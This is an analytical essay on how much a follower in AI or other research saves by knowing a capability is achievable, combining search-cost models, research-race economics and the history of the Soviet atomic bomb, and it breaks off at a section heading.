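# Existence proofs in AI: how much a follower saves by knowing that a capability can be built

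## What a demonstration tells a follower

In mathematics, an existence proof establishes that an object exists, sometimes without producing an example. Engineers and AI researchers use the phrase for a credible demonstration that a capability is achievable, whether or not the demonstration shows how. An aeroplane overhead is an existence proof of powered flight, even to someone who has never seen its engine. The developer that first demonstrates a capability is the leader, and a developer that later tries to match it is a follower. The time between the leader's first demonstration and the follower's match is the catch-up lag. The follower starts out knowing that the capability is achievable, while the leader had to gamble that it was. How much that knowledge helps on its own, without the leader's papers, plans or products, affects how much secrecy can achieve and how to interpret a short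 catch-up lag.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early estimate in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He wrote that a scientist who attacks a problem knowing that it has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

Wiener argued that the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish. This is why people who want to frustrate codebreakers mix meaningless strings of characters into their real messages. A codebreaker who is certain that a text has a meaning can try another key when one fails, but if the text may be noise, each failure is also a reason to suspect that there is nothing to find, and at some point it makes sense to stop. Wiener thought that scientists studying nature were in the same position, and he concluded that the only secret about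 the atomic bomb that the United States might have kept was that one could be built.

Leaders of AI companies have made similar remarks. In December 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new and risky without that knowledge. The site techyes quotes the post and dates it to around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on a new model. ChainCatcher's *Sam Altman expresses gratitude to the OpenAI research team* (2024) dates what appears to be the same thread to 27 December. In the spring of 2026, in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), his host asked why AI models had suddenly become good at writing software. Part of Altman's answer was that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier". In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head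 of Google DeepMind, said while discussing China's AI companies that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it, as Dataconomy reported.

Wiener's "fifty per cent of the way" is a factor of two, and Hassabis's figure is a factor of a hundred. Neither man showed a calculation, and both numbers are best taken as figures of speech. They also differ because Wiener was talking about knowing only that an answer exists, while Hassabis was talking about copying, where the follower may have the leader's papers, code and finished product. Altman's 2024 post was also about copying, but his 2026 answer was about knowing that something is possible. Altman and Hassabis both run companies that look better when the public sees a competitor's work as imitation. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to define what is being measured before believing any number for it.

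### Search cost and execution cost

The phrase "fifty per cent of his way" does not specify what the whole way includes. Search cost is what a developer spends on finding an approach that works, including the approaches that fail. Execution cost is what the developer spends on carrying out the chosen approach, such as building the factory or, in AI, doing the final training run. Published figures often cover only one of these costs. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks, at less than $6 million. That figure is an execution cost and excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran to settle on the design.

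Knowing that a capability is achievable can directly reduce only the cost of search. Its effect on the total cost therefore depends on search's share. If search accounts for a fifth of the total, a follower who skips half the search saves a tenth of the total. In practice, the boundary between search and the other costs blurs, because a full-scale training run that fails is in effect one more experiment.

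Execution requires skill and materials as well as information. In *Loose Talk*, an essay on nuclear secrecy, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) describes how Americans argued after the war over the crucial ingredient of a bomb. One candidate was facts and drawings, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "knowing-that". Another was "knowing-how", the practical skill that people carry with them and cannot fully write out. Ryle held that nobody could derive it from knowing-that. A third view was that knowledge mattered less than control of the uranium and thorium. A demonstration adds to a follower's knowing-that but does not supply the skill or the materials.

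### Four things a demonstration can carry

Leaders seldom release a bare fact. What a follower receives is usually a bundle, and there are four kinds of thing in it.

One thing a demonstration tells a follower is that the capability can be built with about the leader's level of skill and expense. A capability that cost the leader a billion dollars may still be out of reach for a follower with ten million, and a staged or selective demonstration proves only what it shows. A follower who suspects the demonstration was faked still doesn't know whether the capability can be built.

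A demonstration can also tell a follower that a capability is worth having, which doesn't follow from its being possible. People who doubt a project often doubt both. Before Hiroshima, as Shapin recounts, many Allied and German scientists thought a fission weapon was either impossible or too great a drain on a country at war, and the American government took some persuading that the result would be more than a bigger bomb for the existing arsenal. For a commercial product, evidence of worth comes after evidence of feasibility, when customers start paying.

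A demonstration can also provide clues, which are information that makes some approaches more likely than others. Clues include the project's size and duration, the professions of the people on it, and how the finished system behaves. If a chatbot answers quickly and cheaply, for example, each answer can use only a limited amount of computation. Clues range from weak, such as a rumour about the budget, to strong, such as a published description of the method with a few numbers missing, and they can be false.

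Finally, a follower may get usable artefacts, such as code, blueprints, samples, or the system's own outputs. These can spare the follower part of the execution as well as part of the search. With the atomic bomb, the explosion showed that the weapon was feasible and worth building, the official history that the American government published days later supplied clues, and the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over design information, which counts as an artefact.

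Only feasibility and worth count as the existence proof proper, because they are the hardest to keep secret. A leader who demonstrates a capability can withhold clues to the method and artefacts such as code, at least for a while, but cannot hide that the capability is feasible. Its worth is nearly as hard to hide once it is in use.

### The same four things in a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, write prose or produce software. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them, and they fill roughly 350 gigabytes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. When a leader publishes such figures, they are clues from which a follower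 learns what scale was enough. Training compute also sets much of the execution cost, because it determines how many chips a developer needs and for how long.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the training program scores the attempts, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well, so nobody has to write out the right steps in advance. *On DeepSeek's r1* reproduces an abstract describing how DeepSeek applied this method on a large scale to a model called R1-Zero, skipping the usual preliminary stage in which a model imitates worked examples. R1-Zero still developed strong reasoning, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek put back a small set of examples before the reinforcement learning. A follower who reads the abstract learns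 the method and one of its defects, which is much more than an existence proof provides.

DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. This gives a follower almost as much as any artefact can. A follower with the weights has the product of the leader's search and execution, and lacks mainly the training data and the record of what failed.

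Distillation needs less, since it uses the outputs of a large model to train another, usually smaller, model to show similar capabilities (Fortune, 2025). Companies routinely distil their own models to fit them onto phones and other small devices, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models built on open-weight models from other companies. A follower can also distil a competitor's model. In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's outputs, which would have breached OpenAI's terms of service. That possibility complicates almost every recent comparison between AI companies, because a company that sells access to a model also supplies its outputs. A follower who catches up after the model goes on sale may have relied on knowing that the capability could be built, on the outputs, or on both.

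### Where the savings come from

People who think existence proofs are valuable usually have three savings in mind. The follower tests fewer hypotheses, can justify the investment, and knows whom to hire. These savings come from different parts of the information a demonstration provides.

Knowing that a capability is feasible rules out only one hypothesis, that nothing will work. It doesn't show which of the remaining approaches is right. Its value is that a follower, like Wiener's codebreaker, keeps going after a failure that would have made someone less certain give up. Feasibility can even lengthen the list of hypotheses. If a follower had a theory on which the capability was impossible, the demonstration refutes that theory and reopens the approaches it had excluded. The shortening of the list that people tend to picture comes from clues, as when a leader succeeds with a very large,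 general system and its followers drop their small, specialised ones. An artefact can shorten the list to a single entry.

Of a follower's savings, the one in investment comes most clearly from the existence proof itself. A funder weighs the chance and value of success against the cost. Evidence that the capability can be built raises the estimate of the chance, and evidence that it is worth building raises the estimate of the value. The follower saves time rather than money. With a convinced funder, it generally spends more than before, and sooner, but it loses less time to persuasion, half-sized budgets and side projects kept alive as insurance. The catch-up lag can therefore fall a good deal while the follower's total spending stays the same or grows. The demonstration can also discourage investment, because the leader has shown the value of being first, and a follower has to ask what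 coming second would pay.

Hiring divides in a similar way. Knowing that a capability is feasible and worth building gives a follower reason to hire, and may persuade good people to apply. To know that the project needs, say, specialists in running thousands of chips together rather than more linguists, the follower needs clues about who was on the leader's team. A follower who recruits from that team also gains the recruits' know-how, and counting this as a benefit of the demonstration would overstate the demonstration's effect.

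### Replication, emulation and multiple discovery

Followers also differ in what they attempt. Replication is an attempt to rebuild a particular system and match its measured performance, while emulation is building a different system that reaches a similar capability. A replicator needs the leader's clues to know what to rebuild. An emulator may have used only the knowledge that the leader succeeded, so emulation is the better place to look for the effect of that knowledge alone. However, an emulator may also have been working toward the same result before the leader's demonstration.

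Historians use the term multiple discovery for cases where developers reach the same result independently, and Wiener had lived through one. During the Second World War, an integral equation that he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. The projects were in different places and at different levels of secrecy, so nothing could pass between them, and the result had in effect to be discovered three times. Wiener blamed secrecy for the delay, which he put at six months to a year, probably more. The later two projects had no demonstration to follow. All three shared a similar problem and the mathematics of their time, but someone who had only the dates of the solutions could easily have taken the later two projects for quick followers of the first.

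This makes Wiener's fifty per cent harder to test than it looks. He expected other countries to build a bomb within a few years of learning that it was possible because, he said, able scientists and adequate laboratories existed all over the world. Under those same conditions, several countries might have built a bomb without an announcement to prompt them.

Altman's account of coding models has the same difficulty, and he was fairly open about it. He said that people at OpenAI had wondered why several developers crossed the threshold at about the same time. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, he lists better underlying reasoning, enough data, and feedback from programmers already using the tools as reasons, and only then adds the advantage of knowing that the thing can work. Any of the first three could have led several companies to cross it within the same few months,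 even if none had seen a competitor's product.

Crediting the demonstration requires comparing what the follower did with what it would have done if the leader had kept quiet, and nobody observes the second, so dates alone are weak evidence. Records from inside the follower's organisation are stronger evidence if they show what it was funding and which approaches it had rejected before it heard about the demonstration, and what it changed in the weeks afterwards.

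## A worked model of searching with and without a known answer

Suppose a company can think of ten approaches that look equally promising for building a capability nobody has demonstrated. At most one works, and the company puts the chance that one does at 25 per cent. Testing an approach costs $20 million and shows for certain whether it works. A success would be worth $400 million. These numbers are illustrative.

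Each approach has a 2.5 per cent chance of being the right one, so the first test has an expected return of 0.025 × $400 million, or $10 million, but costs $20 million. Later tests are hardly better. Each failure leaves fewer approaches to try, but it also makes it less likely that any of them works. Even after nine failures, the tenth test has only a 3.2 per cent chance of success. Every test costs more than its expected return, so nobody starts the search.

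A company that searched anyway, testing approaches until it found one that worked or reached the end of the list, would spend $177.5 million on average. If one approach works, the company finds it after an average of 5.5 tests, at a cost of $110 million. Lidbetter (2025) shows in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* that the average for n equally likely hiding places is (n + 1)/2. If nothing works, the company pays $200 million for all ten tests. Weighting these two costs by 25 and 75 per cent gives the overall average. Since only one search in four succeeds, the cost per success is $710 million.

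Suppose a leader now demonstrates the capability, and a follower with the same ten approaches learns that one of them works, but not which. The leader must have been more optimistic at the start or valued the result more highly. For the follower, each approach now has a 10 per cent chance of working, and the first test has an expected return of $40 million for a cost of $20 million. The full search is certain to succeed and costs $110 million on average, so the follower goes ahead, with an expected profit of $290 million.

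The drop from $710 million to $110 million is an apparent saving of 85 per cent. The $600 million difference is the cost of the three fruitless searches a funder would pay for, on average, for each success. A comparison of the two companies' accounts would not show this difference, because a leader that searched the same list and found the answer would also have spent $110 million on average. In this model, the demonstration still determines whether the follower's project goes ahead.

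The less likely the capability seemed beforehand, the larger the apparent saving. A starting chance of 25 per cent gives a factor of about 6.5. Wiener's factor of two corresponds to a starting chance of about 65 per cent, and Hassabis's factor of a hundred corresponds to one of just under 2 per cent.

The demonstration doesn't have to be fully convincing either. Searching the whole list is worthwhile once the company puts the chance above about 41 per cent, so an announcement it only half believes can be enough to start a project. In 1989 two scientists in Utah announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Others rushed to repeat the experiment, and research tapered off when most attempts failed, as Hussain recounts in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*. A company that already put the chance above 41 per cent would have searched anyway, running the same tests in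 the same order, so the demonstration would have saved it nothing.

### Why feasibility doesn't show where to look

The follower starts with a probability p that some approach works and a probability pᵢ that approach i works. If approach i works, then something works, so once the follower knows that something works, the probability of approach i becomes pᵢ/p. Every approach's probability is divided by the same p, so an approach that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. If p is 0.25, all ten probabilities quadruple.

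The best order of search depends only on those ratios and on the costs. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) treated research projects as closed boxes that cost money to open. If all the projects aim at the same prize, the researcher should next open the box with the highest probability of success per dollar. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1968) proved a matching result for a searcher who may quit at any time, including when the object may not be in any searchable box. If all the rewards are equal, the searcher should either search the box with the highest probability per dollar or stop. Multiplying every probability by four leaves the same box at the top, so it can change only whether to search or stop.

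An uneven list shows both halves of this result. Suppose one approach, the favourite, has a 10 per cent chance and the other nine share the remaining 15 points equally. Without a demonstration, the company tests the favourite, because a tenth of $400 million is more than $20 million. If the favourite fails, each of the others has less than a 2 per cent chance and the company gives up. With a demonstration, the favourite has a 40 per cent chance and the follower still tests it first. If the favourite fails, each of the other nine has an 11 per cent chance, worth $44 million, so the follower keeps testing until it finds the answer.

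Persistence is worth more when tests are unreliable, as they often are in research, where a good idea can fail because somebody implemented it badly. Lidbetter's review gives the average number of tests needed when a test of the right approach succeeds with probability q: n/q − (n − 1)/2. With ten approaches and q at one half, that is 15.5 tests, or $310 million. A follower who knows that the answer exists should go through the list again after a failed first pass, and still expects to make $90 million. A company that started with a 25 per cent estimate that the answer exists would have lowered it to about 14 per cent after the same failed pass. Wiener's two codebreakers differ in the same way.

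The right approach may be one the follower hasn't thought of. If the follower had given a 25 per cent chance to its own list and another 25 per cent to approaches not on it, the demonstration would raise each to 50 per cent. Each approach on the list would then have a 5 per cent chance, and the expected profit from searching the list would be $45 million instead of $290 million.

Besides showing that an answer exists, a demonstration gives a little information about which approach worked, because a particular leader found it. If the leader was more likely to try some approaches than others, its success favours those approaches. For example, when a laboratory known for one technique succeeds, followers have reason to favour that technique even if the laboratory publishes nothing. This information is a clue, so it doesn't multiply every probability by the same factor.

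### The value of a clue

Suppose the follower knows that one of its ten approaches works and also has a clue that points to two of them. It tests those two first. If the clue is right, the search takes 1.5 tests on average and costs $30 million. If the clue is wrong, the follower needs an average of 4.5 more tests after the first two to find the working approach among the other eight, for a total of $130 million. Without a clue, the search costs $110 million on average.

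| Chance that the clue is right | Average search cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | $130 million |
| 20% | $110 million |
| 50% | $80 million |
| 80% | $50 million |
| 100% | $30 million |

If r is the chance that the clue is right, the average cost in millions of dollars is 30r + 130(1 − r), or 130 − 100r. This is below the average of 110 without a clue whenever r is above 20 per cent, the chance that two approaches picked at random include the right one. Any clue that does better than chance is therefore worth following. A right clue saves $80 million, while a wrong one adds $20 million. Even a clue known to be false is useful, because the follower can skip those two approaches and search the other eight for $90 million.

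This assumes that the follower turns back after two failures. If it instead concludes that the capability is beyond it and gives up, a right clue leads to a profit of $370 million and a wrong one to a loss of $40 million. Searching without a clue would have made $290 million, so the clue is worth having only if it is right more than about 80 per cent of the time.

The opposite mistake is to persist too long. A company that has hired specialists in the two favoured approaches may blame the failures on details and pay for five more tests of them. A wrong clue then raises the total to $230 million, and the break-even reliability is 60 per cent. Most of the harm from a false clue therefore comes from how the follower responds to the first failures.

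Learning that the capability is feasible is also worth less to a follower that already has a good clue. Suppose a company's clue favours two approaches and is right 80 per cent of the time if any approach works. Without a demonstration, the company puts feasibility at 25 per cent, so each favoured approach has a 10 per cent chance of working, which makes it worth testing those two but not the rest. If the capability is in fact feasible, the company makes $288 million on average without a demonstration and $350 million with one, because it will then continue if the first two tests fail. The demonstration is therefore worth $62 million to this company, compared with the full $290 million to a company with no clue, which would otherwise have stayed out.

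### Adding execution cost

So far, a successful test has been enough to deliver the capability. Suppose the follower must then spend another $100 million to carry out the approach at full scale. Neither knowing that the capability is feasible nor having a clue reduces this cost. With feasibility known and no clue, the total is $210 million. An 80 per cent clue still saves $60 million, but that is 29 per cent of the total, down from 55 per cent. If execution cost $1 billion, and the prize were large enough to justify it, the same clue would save about 5 per cent of the total.

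Execution cost also raises the confidence a company needs before it starts. With the prize at $400 million, an execution cost of $100 million raises the threshold for searching the whole list from 41 per cent to 51 per cent. Once execution costs more than $290 million, a follower without a clue should stay out even if it knows the capability is feasible.

In AI, the final training run often accounts for less than half of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over recent twelve-month periods. If a follower with OpenAI's proportions could halve its spending on everything except the final run, it would save about 45 per cent of its R&D compute spending.

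That figure is generous, because much of the remainder doesn't count as search in the model. It includes generating training data, basic research and training models that the company never releases, and a follower would have to do some of that work however much it knew. Compute spending also leaves out salaries. MiniMax and Z.ai are followers themselves, but still spent most of their compute budgets on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should be able to skip experiments and so devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

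Execution takes time as well as money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Knowing the method doesn't remove that part of the catch-up lag.

### Parallel tests, related approaches and unequal prizes

Knowing that a capability can be built makes it sensible for a follower to pay for speed by testing several approaches at once. Testing one at a time takes 5.5 rounds on average and costs $110 million, while testing two at a time takes three rounds and costs $120 million. If a round lasts three months, the follower pays 9 per cent more to cut the average search from sixteen and a half months to nine. Testing all ten together takes three months and costs $200 million. A follower who is sure of a $400 million prize can afford that, but a company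 that sees only a 25 per cent chance that the capability can be built would lose $100 million on average.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, found the case for parallel development clearest when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which option is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. The demonstration strengthens the case for backing many approaches by making the benefits more certain, but weakens it by making each approach more likely to work.

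The model also assumes that only one of the ten approaches can work, so a failure makes each of the others more likely to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that basic research is sometimes like this. In other cases, approaches succeed or fail together. If the ten are five variants each of two ideas, and every variant of the right idea works, a follower who knows that the capability is feasible can tell from one test which idea is right, and expects to spend $30 million. A company that puts the chance of feasibility at 25 per cent would start without a demonstration, because its first test has a 12.5 per cent chance of winning $400 million. News of feasibility matters most when there are many approaches and a failure in one teaches little about the rest.

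The common multiplier still applies when approaches are correlated, because if approach i works then something works. But correlation affects the rule for choosing the next test, since a test may be worth running for what it shows about other approaches. Weitzman lists learning about correlated projects among the things the rule leaves out.

When approaches differ in cost, knowing that one of them works still doesn't change which to test first. An approach with a 5 per cent chance that costs $5 million to test should come before one with a 10 per cent chance that costs $20 million, even after a demonstration quadruples both chances. Unequal prizes are an exception. Suppose approach A has a 5 per cent chance of a result worth $800 million, approach B has a 10 per cent chance of one worth $150 million, and eight others each have a 1.25 per cent chance of one worth $150 million. Every test costs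 $20 million. Without a demonstration, only A is worth testing. Once the company knows that one of the ten works, it will search until it finds the answer, and the cheapest way to do that is to begin with B, because it is likelier than A to work. The demonstration changes the first test here only because it makes B worth testing.

The follower's prize may also be smaller than the leader's, because the leader has taken the customers or the patent. If coming second is worth $200 million, the follower still expects a profit of $90 million. If the prize is below $110 million, the follower stays out unless it has a clue. With an 80 per cent clue, any prize above $50 million is enough to justify the search.

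### Races, and waiting for someone else to try

A rival's success is therefore both good and bad news for a follower. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models both effects. Firms in the model don't know the hazard rate, which is the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning the race falls, but the firm also learns that the project may not be so hard. Choi sums up the second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" A firm that falls behind may speed up in this model, whereas in many earlier models of research races it slowed down or dropped out. Choi adds that the model could explain why firms sometimes shelve their innovations, presumably because showing them would encourage rivals.

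Later models examine what happens when no success arrives. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race. In Hussain's model, a firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it were certain the innovation was feasible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to feasibility. A firm that puts that probability at 25 per cent makes a quarter of the effort, so learning that the innovation is feasible would quadruple its effort, the same factor as in the ten-approach model. Its spending would rise sixteenfold, because spending rises with the square of effort. These increases assume that the race is still open. If the news comes from a rival's finished product, the rival may already have taken the prize.

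The transistor is a historical case in which knowing that something could be built might have been enough for rivals to build it. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history by Braun and MacDonald, who argued that by the end of 1947 semiconductor research was so advanced in so many places that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor from that knowledge alone. In the model's terms, those organisations had short lists of approaches and low execution costs. The figure is a judgement about how many could have made one, not a count of those that did.

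A company may prefer to let another company pay for such a useful demonstration. Suppose two companies each put the chance of feasibility at 45 per cent. A company that searches alone expects to make $20.5 million. If it waits while the other searches, it has a 45 per cent chance of learning that the capability is feasible, after which its own search is worth $290 million. Waiting is then worth $130.5 million, ignoring the delay and assuming that coming second pays as well as coming first. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the prize for coming second is above about $156 million. But both companies have the same reason to wait, and if both do, neither learns whether the capability is feasible.

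Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analysed this problem in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Each player divides its effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that is either good for everyone or worthless for everyone. The players see each other's results. While nobody succeeds, their shared belief that the risky option is good declines, and it declines faster the more they experiment. The first success raises it to 100 per cent. One of the paper's examples is oil companies deciding whether to drill in an unexplored area.

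Keller and colleagues proved that free-riding makes the outcome inefficient whenever the players base their choices only on the current shared belief. If all the players behave alike, the group gives up at the same level of belief as a single player would, so adding players does not increase the total amount of experimentation. Suppose a good risky option pays twice as much as the safe one, and a player working on it full-time has successes at a rate equal to the discount rate. The paper's formulas imply that a single player gives up when belief falls to one third, while five cooperating players would continue until it fell to one seventh. Starting from even odds, the cooperating group would carry out about 2.6 times as much experimentation as the single player before giving up.

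A player in this game loses nothing when another succeeds, but companies competing for the same customers do, so they have less reason to wait and may wait too little. Dasgupta and Maskin found that when the winner takes nearly everything, competitors tend to choose research projects that are too similar. Showing only that a capability can be built doesn't make their choices more varied, because followers who ranked the approaches the same way beforehand still do afterwards and will all test the same one first.

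Real companies also see their rivals' spending more easily than their results. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies players who can see each other's choices but not the outcomes. A player who has had no success may hide this and keep experimenting so that the other player thinks the project is promising and does more of the work. A rival's large, continuing investment is therefore weaker evidence of feasibility than a working result.

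## The Soviet atomic bomb after Hiroshima

Wiener's claim that the atomic bomb had only one secret can be checked against the history of the Soviet bomb. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In between, Soviet scientists could draw on the knowledge that a bomb had worked, an American book about how the work had been done, and documents from spies. Many Soviet records became public in the 1990s, so historians can compare what Soviet leaders funded before and after Hiroshima.

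An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Bomb builders can use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest, which is called enrichment, takes enormous plants. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and chemists then have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

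### A small wartime project

Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before any spy reported on one. The Stanford historian David Holloway says that in 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of explosive material (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In February of that year, V.A. Maslov urged the government to organise work on military uses of atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Germany invaded in June, and most of the physicists moved to war work.

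In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, told the British government that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that one could be ready in perhaps two to three years. A Soviet agent passed the report to Moscow, where it arrived in October. He was almost certainly John Cairncross, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb. The same month, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt on the British findings. Roosevelt told him to explore the idea, but nobody in Moscow acted on the report.

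The idea came up again in 1942. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans were hiding a project, and wrote to Stalin in April. Stalin also received intelligence about German work on a bomb. On 28 September he signed an order for a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge.

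Progress was slow. According to a report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), an apparatus for separating uranium-235 was due by 1 January 1943, but in February the project had only a draft design and some of the parts. In a wartime letter to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, Kurchatov pleaded for more support and pointed to the "colossal development of this work abroad".

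In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the spy reports with overturning a Soviet assumption that nobody could build a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. But the reports led to very little new funding. In May 1945, with Germany defeated, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about 1,000 people or fewer.

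### From Potsdam to the test

Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July 1945, with an expected yield equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July. At the Potsdam Conference later that month, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants later wrote that Stalin spoke afterwards of speeding up the Soviet project. He did not change his plans for entering the war against Japan until after the bombing of Hiroshima.

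On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. The decree created a special committee under Beria and a directorate to manage the necessary plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

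Kurchatov's experimental reactor achieved a chain reaction on 25 December 1946. A much larger reactor for producing plutonium started up in the Urals on 10 June 1948. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996) reports, from a reunion of Soviet bomb builders near Moscow, that the project had enough plutonium for one bomb by the end of June 1949. The Soviets tested the bomb two months later.

### Why the explosion was more convincing than the spies

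Spy reports had already convinced Kurchatov, the project's chief scientist, but he didn't control its funding. When he read the MAUD report in late 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

The war is enough to explain why the Soviet Union did little about a bomb in 1941 and 1942. German troops were approaching Moscow when the MAUD report arrived, and a weapon that might be ready in three years could not stop them. The war is a weaker explanation for May 1945, when the project's leaders still asked for only 400 people, even though Germany had surrendered and Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The country was exhausted and faced another campaign in the Far East, but within months Stalin found the resources for a vastly larger effort.

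Beria also distrusted the reports. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), a review of Holloway's book, cites an intelligence officer who recalled Beria's suspicion that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future". The suspicion was reasonable, because an enemy could easily have forged a report, and the Soviet Union could have checked the report's main conclusion only by doing much of the work. After Hiroshima, no one needed to trust a spy or understand the physics to see that the bomb had worked, because an enemy could not fake the destruction of a city.

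Hiroshima also showed Soviet leaders how useful a bomb could be. The explosion was more destructive than they had expected, and they saw its effect on Japan. Speakers at the reunion that Reed and Kramish attended thought that Stalin had known about the American project during the war but grasped its political importance only after Hiroshima. In Holloway's account, Stalin didn't expect war soon but feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

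Unlike in the search model, the leader's success made the follower's prize larger, because one of Stalin's main reasons for wanting a bomb was that the Americans had one. This makes it harder to say how much the information alone was worth. Part of Stalin's response was to a new threat, and his response would have been weaker if he had only learned, from a source he trusted, that a bomb was possible.

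Wiener's version of the claim is too simple for this case. Soviet intelligence had known the supposed secret, that a bomb could be built, since 1941. But the men who controlled the budget had no reason to believe it, or to put a bomb ahead of everything else, until Hiroshima.

### The published report and the stolen documents

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government released clues to how the bomb was built in the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department, wrote the report. It was supposed to contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one to two years, according to a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council by Michael Gordin, a historian of science at Princeton.

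That rule still allowed Smyth to reveal a great deal. Soviet planners could learn from his report and other open sources how many plants they needed, the order of the main processes, and much of what factory workers had to know. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that the report "clearly indicates the road" other nations would have to travel. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book about the end of the American monopoly, quotes his remark from the book.

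By the end of 1945 Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies of the Smyth Report in Russian, and scientists on the project used it as a textbook. The first American printing mentioned that an unforeseen by-product of fission nearly stopped the large American reactors from running. American officials cut that sentence from the next edition, but the Russian edition included it.

Gordin thinks that open sources gave the Soviet project more than espionage did, partly because people could share them. The project had about 1,000 pages of relevant spy material, but Beria showed it only to the heads of large laboratories and their deputies, after they had signed a secrecy pledge. Kurchatov passed on what he had read by suggesting lines of research in meetings as if they were his own. Many of his colleagues admired his intuition and learned only in the late 1980s that some of his ideas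 had come from espionage. The documents were also haphazard and often out of date, and none gave the scale of the equipment, so readers could not tell how large a factory had to be.

The spies still supplied information that the published report did not. In 1943 Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that their information let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". That year, intelligence on plutonium's properties helped make it the preferred material. Later, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, sent what Gordin considers the crucial warning, that the simplest kind of bomb does not work with plutonium.

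In that design, called a gun, an explosive charge fires one piece of material into another to start the chain reaction. It works with enriched uranium, but plutonium gives off so many stray neutrons that the reaction starts too early and the bomb fizzles. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium from all sides at once. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure when the warning came. Without the warning, they might have discovered the problem only after building the reactors and separating the plutonium.

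### What copying the design saved

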